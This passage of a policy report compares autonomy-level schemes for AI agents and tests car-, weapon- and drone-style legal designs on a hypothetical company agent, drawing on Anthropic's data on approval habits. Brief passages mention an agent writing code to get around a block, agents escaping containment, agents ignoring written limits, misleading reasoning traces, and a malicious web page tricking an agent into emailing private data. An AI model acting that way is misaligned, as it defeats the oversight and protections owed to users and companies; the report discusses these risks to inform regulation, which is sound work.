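| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on exchanges between agents |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

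One setting in AutoGen largely determines the rating for human involvement. A developer can set it to "always", which makes the agent ask for a person's input after every step, or to "never", which lets the agent continue without waiting for input.

Three researchers rated ten applications, giving eight the highest autonomy rating for actions and seven the highest for human involvement. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools that are hard to assess. This low agreement is a serious weakness for legal use, because what an agent can do largely determines the harm it can cause.

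Code inspection is inexpensive and doesn't depend on the developer's stated intentions, but it doesn't show how people use the agent. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that tries several search tools before asking. An application may also consult a person through one agent while others work unobserved. Whoever deploys the software can change a setting from "always" to "never", so inspecting the developer's version would not be enough.

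*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines six levels of autonomy by the rights a system can exercise without human involvement at the moment of action. A system may use tools from the third level, take actions from the fourth and delegate work to other agents from the fifth. An auditor could compare these rights with the access a company has given the agent.

The level at which a system starts to act may matter more than the other levels. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls levels of autonomy a "fallacy" because they put a chatbot and an agent that operates other software on one spectrum, as if they differed only in how closely people supervise them. A legislature could answer much of this objection by imposing duties that apply once a system is allowed to act, even if it kept the rest of the scale.

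### Company schemes in 2026

Companies mostly use levels to decide what they will let their own agents do. Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offered a draft for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (January 2026). Based on conversations and industry surveys, he estimated that most organizations using agents had no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy.

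| Level | What the AI system may do | Who might authorize it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give information or advice only | Not specified |
| 1 | Carry out each action after a person approves it | Business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan after a person approves it | Manager and security team |
| 3 | Act within set limits and refer other cases to a person | Review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad area while people watch for problems | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
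| 5 | Set its own goals | Nobody: unsuitable for companies today |

Reavis wants software to enforce the limits, because a policy that confines an agent to test systems is of little use if the agent can still reach live ones. He leaves open how an auditor would verify a level. He also cites the driving levels as a vocabulary that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand, although the Law Commissions had found otherwise.

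*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades how much accountability an organization will accept for an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort their own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels. Some scales cover a single field, such as the six levels for data analysis in *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) and the three for medicine in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026).

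With so many scales, a level number means little unless the scale is named. Suppose an agent pays invoices of up to $1,000 and asks a manager about larger ones. Reavis's draft puts it at Level 3, but Feng and colleagues put it at Level 4 because the manager's only role is to approve. If a contract made the developer liable "from Level 4" without naming a scale, each side could claim that the other was liable for a mistaken payment.

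Ordinary software can easily enforce the invoice agent's limit by comparing an amount with $1,000, but an instruction to ask before doing anything "consequential" relies on the agent's own judgement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the agents it studied could send email, run commands and manage files, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. It therefore placed them at Level 2 of a six-level scale by the researcher Mirsky, on which agents can recognise their limits only from Level 3. A company could give such agents permissions that match a much higher level on another scale.

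### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should stop short of the highest level. The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, grade agents by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls:

1. The model's output doesn't affect what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
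3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues call only the last level fully autonomous. They argue that people give up more control at each level, which increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it, and an error in one step can carry over into the next. At the first four levels, developers still decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such a block. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify full autonomy, and prefer agents that people keep some control over.

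They reached this view by reviewing research, product marketing and news reports, and considering how autonomy affects values such as accuracy and privacy. They explain how harm could happen but don't measure how often it happens at each level. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little chance to do the same, so the 1980 example supports human control mainly where people can check the computer independently.

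"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy in two ways, and either would be difficult to write into a ban. In the paper's list of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, which would cover many ordinary programming assistants. Elsewhere the paper adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". A developer could avoid meeting that definition by setting any constraint, however loose.

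*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues consider opposing views, including that fully autonomous AI could help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, hope it will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

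Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they give two narrow reasons for building them. An agent might work in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect the outside world, or developers might show that user involvement makes the results worse, for instance because the material is too complex for users to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it reliably acts as people intend.

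These positions are closer than the titles suggest, and they differ mainly on whether containment works. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping containment. Mitchell and colleagues' alternative, a partly autonomous agent, is safer only if the person in control notices problems in time, which drivers and weapon operators have often failed to do.

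### How the proposals compare

Of the proposals here, only Feng and colleagues' would have an outside body certify an agent's level before use. Most of the others leave grading to developers and companies, or don't specify who does it.

| Proposal | What it grades | Who grades | Evidence | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | How people and AI share the work | Not specified | Description of how people use the system | None |
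| Interface | Range of tasks, control and access to tools | Courts and insurers could use it | No agreed test; logs would help | None yet; meant to guide liability |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Outside certifier | Autonomy case and assisted evaluation | None; a certificate would set a maximum level |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Not specified | Description of the system; measures still to be developed | None; meant to inform regulation |
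| Cihon and colleagues | Five features of the software | Code inspectors | Source code | None |
| Reavis | Which actions need approval | Organization using the agent | Not settled | None; internal sign-off only |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program the model controls | Not specified | Design of the software | None; developers should not build the top level |

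## Testing the three legal designs on an AI agent

Lawmakers could regulate AI agents in the ways they have regulated cars, weapons and drones. A hypothetical software company has an agent that can change the company's code, send email from its accounts and pay with its card. At 9 a.m. the agent asks an engineer before each action. At noon the engineer, tired of approving each one, switches on automatic approval. At 3 p.m. the agent, still running on the same AI model, starts four other agents to share the work.

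### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but it covers this one. Its definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't grade those levels. An agent that asks before every action and one that runs unattended both fit the definition.

The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. For the listed uses, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider, the company that develops the system, can claim an exemption if, for example, the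 system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. A person's role may help to prove that, but adding an approval step isn't enough by itself. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The software company's agent is therefore probably not high-risk while it fixes bugs and pays for web hosting, with or without approvals. If the company has it rank job applicants, it probably is high-risk, even at 9 a.m., when the engineer checks everything. Who has to meet the provider's duties depends on how the developer presented the agent. A developer that markets an agent for almost any task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending them. According to the European Commission, a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude such uses if the advertising promotes them. If the developer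 clearly excluded recruitment, the software company changes the agent's purpose by having it rank applicants, and so takes on the provider's duties.

Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruitment agent on automatic approval would probably need stronger oversight than one that asks before acting, though both are high-risk. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

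The Act comes closest to making autonomy a legal trigger in its rules on general-purpose models, the AI models that underlie most agents. A model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when officials decide whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Once a model is designated, its provider has to manage that risk. The trigger applies to the model, so nothing the engineer does at noon affects it.

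Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has written voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Organisations still remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework separates an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself). It describes four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. These are similar to Feng and colleagues' user roles.

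IMDA treats autonomy as one of several risk factors, along with access to sensitive data, task complexity and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. It suggests requiring human approval before irreversible steps such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Under this advice, the engineer could let the agent edit test code unattended after noon but should keep approving its emails and payments.

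### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on approval habits. Anthropic studied sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) that customers' agents made through its public API, which outside developers use to build products.

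| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions on full automatic approval | About 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that a person interrupted | 5% for people with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
| Length of a typical (median) turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
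| API tool calls with apparent human involvement | 73% |
| API tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

The engineer's switch at noon is therefore ordinary behaviour. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each step, let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, but it doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. People gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

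Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A company couldn't safely rely on the agent to identify every action that needs a human decision.

On the API, people took some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. Irreversible actions were a small share of the sample but still numbered about 8,000. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a customer's agent was working on live systems, so some of these actions may have been tests.

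These figures cover one supplier's models in late 2025 and early 2026. A later study by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which may make it hard to keep reading approval requests carefully. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also measured turn length and human involvement by combining Claude Code usage records with data from the code-hosting site GitHub, so organisations other than the developer can produce such statistics too.

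Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer that regulators consider whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules. Its alternative also relies on people noticing failures without an alarm, which drivers and weapon crews have often failed to do.

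### One day under three kinds of law

The table classifies the company's agent at each stage of the day under rules modelled on those for cars, weapons and drones.

| Basis of the rule | 9 a.m.: agent asks first | Noon: automatic approval | 3 p.m.: five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent, as for cars | Supervised, if the developer tells users to check every action | Still supervised, unless automatic approval counts as a separate feature | Same as at noon |
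| Who selects each consequential action, as for weapons | Engineer selects, so no special review | Agent selects and the engineer can stop it, so review needed | Agents select, perhaps unwatched, so review needed |
| Risk of the operation, as for drones | Depends on what the agent can reach and spend | Same possible harm, one safeguard fewer | Greater possible harm, unless the agents share one set of limits |

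### Design intent and the automatic-approval switch

A law could require a permit and incident reports for AI agents designed to act without human approval, as California does for cars designed to drive without supervision. The developer would have these duties and would be the first to judge whether its product is covered. If the manual tells users to check every action, the agent would count as a supervised product. If an engineer using it stopped checking, the agent would stay in that class and much of the blame would shift to the engineer, as with a driver who falls asleep in a supervised car.

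But the developer supplied the switch, and SAE assigns levels to features, so a regulator could treat automatic approval as a separate feature that needs a permit. The developer could reply that this mode is supervised too, because users must still watch the activity log and press "stop" if necessary. Carmakers make much the same argument when they use the Level 2 loophole. A regulator who doubted it would have to use design documents, advertising and default settings to prove what the developer intended.

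The AI Act offers a partial remedy because it defines intended purpose by sales material and public statements as well as instructions. Under a similar rule for autonomy, an advertisement telling customers to let the agent work overnight would be evidence against a "supervised" label.

A developer could evade the rule by leaving out the switch and letting someone else publish a small program that clicks "approve". The law would still classify the product as supervised, even if thousands of customers ran it unattended. Lawmakers could make the developer responsible for this foreseeable use, but the rule would then cover how people use the agent as well as what its maker intended.

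### Who selects the payee

A law modelled on the Pentagon's directive would focus on who chooses the payee, the email recipient or the command to run. Lawmakers would first have to list the actions that count as consequential, perhaps starting with IMDA's examples of deletions, messages and payments.

At 9 a.m. the engineer approves a $400 payment to a named hosting company, so a person has selected the action. After noon the agent selects payees itself while the engineer can still intervene, as in the Pentagon's operator-supervised class. The Pentagon exempts some defensive weapons in that class from senior review, and a law for agents might similarly exempt work on a test copy of the code, but not payments.

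The company would have to carry out the review before anyone turned on automatic approval, since senior managers can't meet in the seconds between a click and a payment. The 2023 directive deals with this problem by generally requiring review of a weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. IMDA describes a comparable internal process at the drugmaker MSD, which sorts agents into five levels of agency and sends those at the higher levels for technical review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also installing software to enforce its policies while agents run before it enables higher levels of autonomy.

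The company would have to prove who selected each action. It could use a log to show whether the engineer approved a particular payee and amount, which is better evidence than investigators usually have after a drone strike. The company could most easily game the rule by getting approvals so broad that the agent still makes nearly every choice. For example, an approval to "refund anyone with a reasonable complaint", unlike one to "refund these 12 customers", would let the agent choose who gets a refund, much as an order to attack any tank of a certain model lets a weapon choose its target.

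Standing approvals create a harder borderline case. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. IMDA gives the example of a developer who allows CodeBuddy to fetch documentation from a website. A later command might begin the same way but also write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if the new command looks suspicious, but a legal rule would have to define when two commands are similar enough for one approval to cover both.

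The engineer might also approve everything without reading it. If the agent proposes 240 actions between 9 a.m. and noon, the engineer has an average of 45 seconds to review each one, with no time left for other work. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how fast they respond. Few rejections may indicate rubber-stamping, though they may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

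### The risk of the operation and a responsible operator

Under the drone model, the company would be the operator and would have to show that its safeguards match the risk. The assessment would cover how much the agent can spend, whom it can email, whether it can change live software and which of its actions the company could reverse. These factors would replace the population density and air traffic considered under SORA.

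Automatic approval removes a check that might have prevented a mistaken payment, though it doesn't increase the amount the payment can cost. To stay in the same risk class, the company might need to set a $500 daily limit on the card and delay outgoing emails by an hour. When the agent starts four others at 3 p.m., the five could lose $2,500 in a day if each has its own $500 limit, but at most $500 if they share one. The regulator can assess that potential loss without deciding whether five agents are more autonomous than one.

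Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, uses a scheme of this kind for its own IT requests. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer, subject to regular audits |
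| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

As with the delivery drone, no single autonomy level would describe this agent. The scores still involve judgment. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person will still know what they read after the access is revoked.

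An auditor can check many of the relevant facts without knowing what the developer intended. Before each monthly run, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, gives its payroll agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential, blocks any that exceed it and records the attempt. An official could verify the limit before the agent paid anyone.

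A company might try to avoid a risk-based rule by dividing one large action into small ones. If payments above $500 require approval, it could make ten payments of $490 without approval, so a limit on the daily total works better than a limit on each payment. A company could also divide a risky job among several agents that each look harmless. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

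The company could also game the requirement for a responsible operator by naming a junior employee who can't change the agents' permissions or budget. Similarly, a drone company might name a pilot who can do little more than tell the drone to land.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent that controls a computer and browser has no natural equivalent of a car's operational design domain, since it can do almost anything a person could do with them. A company can set a boundary by confining the agent to a test system or a list of approved websites. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over written instructions, which an agent may ignore. But each company sets these limits for its own installation, so a developer can't certify them in advance for every customer.

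Permissions can also change in seconds, whereas a car's permit may last for years. The engineer could add the payroll system to the agent's tools mid-task. According to IMDA, existing identity systems handle this poorly, especially when one agent creates others. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. People also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so an engineer who isn't allowed to issue refunds couldn't create an agent that issues them.

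Thousands of customers may use one model in very different ways, and its developer may not know how much autonomy each customer gives it. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session, and it can't see whether a customer reviews the results later. It describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model. This is a strong objection to assigning an autonomy level to a model, but a weaker one to assigning a level to a finished product such as a coding agent, whose developer chooses the tools and default settings.

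In some ways agents are easier to regulate than vehicles or weapons. A company can hold an agent's payment for an hour while someone checks it, but a car has to brake immediately. Most agent actions also seem reversible, unlike a crash. But stopping an agent can cause harm. If an engineer stops one halfway through moving a database, some records may be missing from both the old copy and the new one.

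Agents act through software, so a company can record every action, the settings in force and any approval. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that companies should have to prove they oversaw each action, because an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. With a complete log, an investigator could see that the engineer switched on automatic approval at 12:02 and that the third agent sent a disputed email at 15:40.

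A log can't show whether the engineer read a request before approving it. IMDA also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not explain its behaviour accurately. The company controls the log and might alter it after an accident, so lawmakers would have to require secure storage and give investigators access. They would also need to protect customers whose private emails appear in the log.

### Arguments for each design

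The main advantage of autonomy levels is that they make people's duties clear. At noon the engineer needs to know whether to keep watching, and "supervised" is easier to understand than a risk assessment. Levels also draw attention to the loss of human approval, which a rule based only on spending limits could miss. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise uses autonomy to help determine how much oversight a high-risk system needs.

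But an agent's autonomy level is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Anthropic had Claude score groups of API actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A permit requirement based on autonomy could cover the reminders and miss the medical records. The scores are only rough comparisons, but few people would consider the reminders riskier than the medical records. Levels would be more useful as a setting that the agent displays to its user and records in its log than as the basis for a permit.

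A risk-based rule would focus scrutiny on the medical records, and a company would gain little by calling its agent an "assistant". Critics can object that regulators have no equivalent of a population map for estimating an agent's risks. Two permissions that seem safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that reads private email and browses the web could encounter a malicious page that tricks it into sending the emails to a stranger. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of how likely an accident is, but it is less of an objection to limits on the worst outcome, such as a cap on total spending.

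Making the company responsible works even when the classification is wrong. If the third agent emails customer data to the wrong address, the customers could hold the company accountable without proving who selected the recipient. The company chose what the agent was permitted to do, and it benefits from the agent's work, so it usually has the means and the incentive to prevent mistakes.

The company may object that it bought the agent from a developer that disclosed little about how the agent works. IMDA advises organisations in this position to negotiate clearer contracts or restrict what the agent can do. MSD, for example, confines agents built into other companies' software to that software by default. A small firm has less bargaining power, so lawmakers could let it recover its losses from the developer if the agent exceeds a limit the developer promised to enforce.

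The company might also blame the engineer who switched on automatic approval, as prosecutors blamed the safety driver and not Uber after the Tempe crash. A law could make that harder by placing the duty on the company and requiring it to name a manager who controls the agents' permissions and budget. Liability alone would do little for customers whose private data had already leaked, so the company would also need to limit which data the agents can reach.
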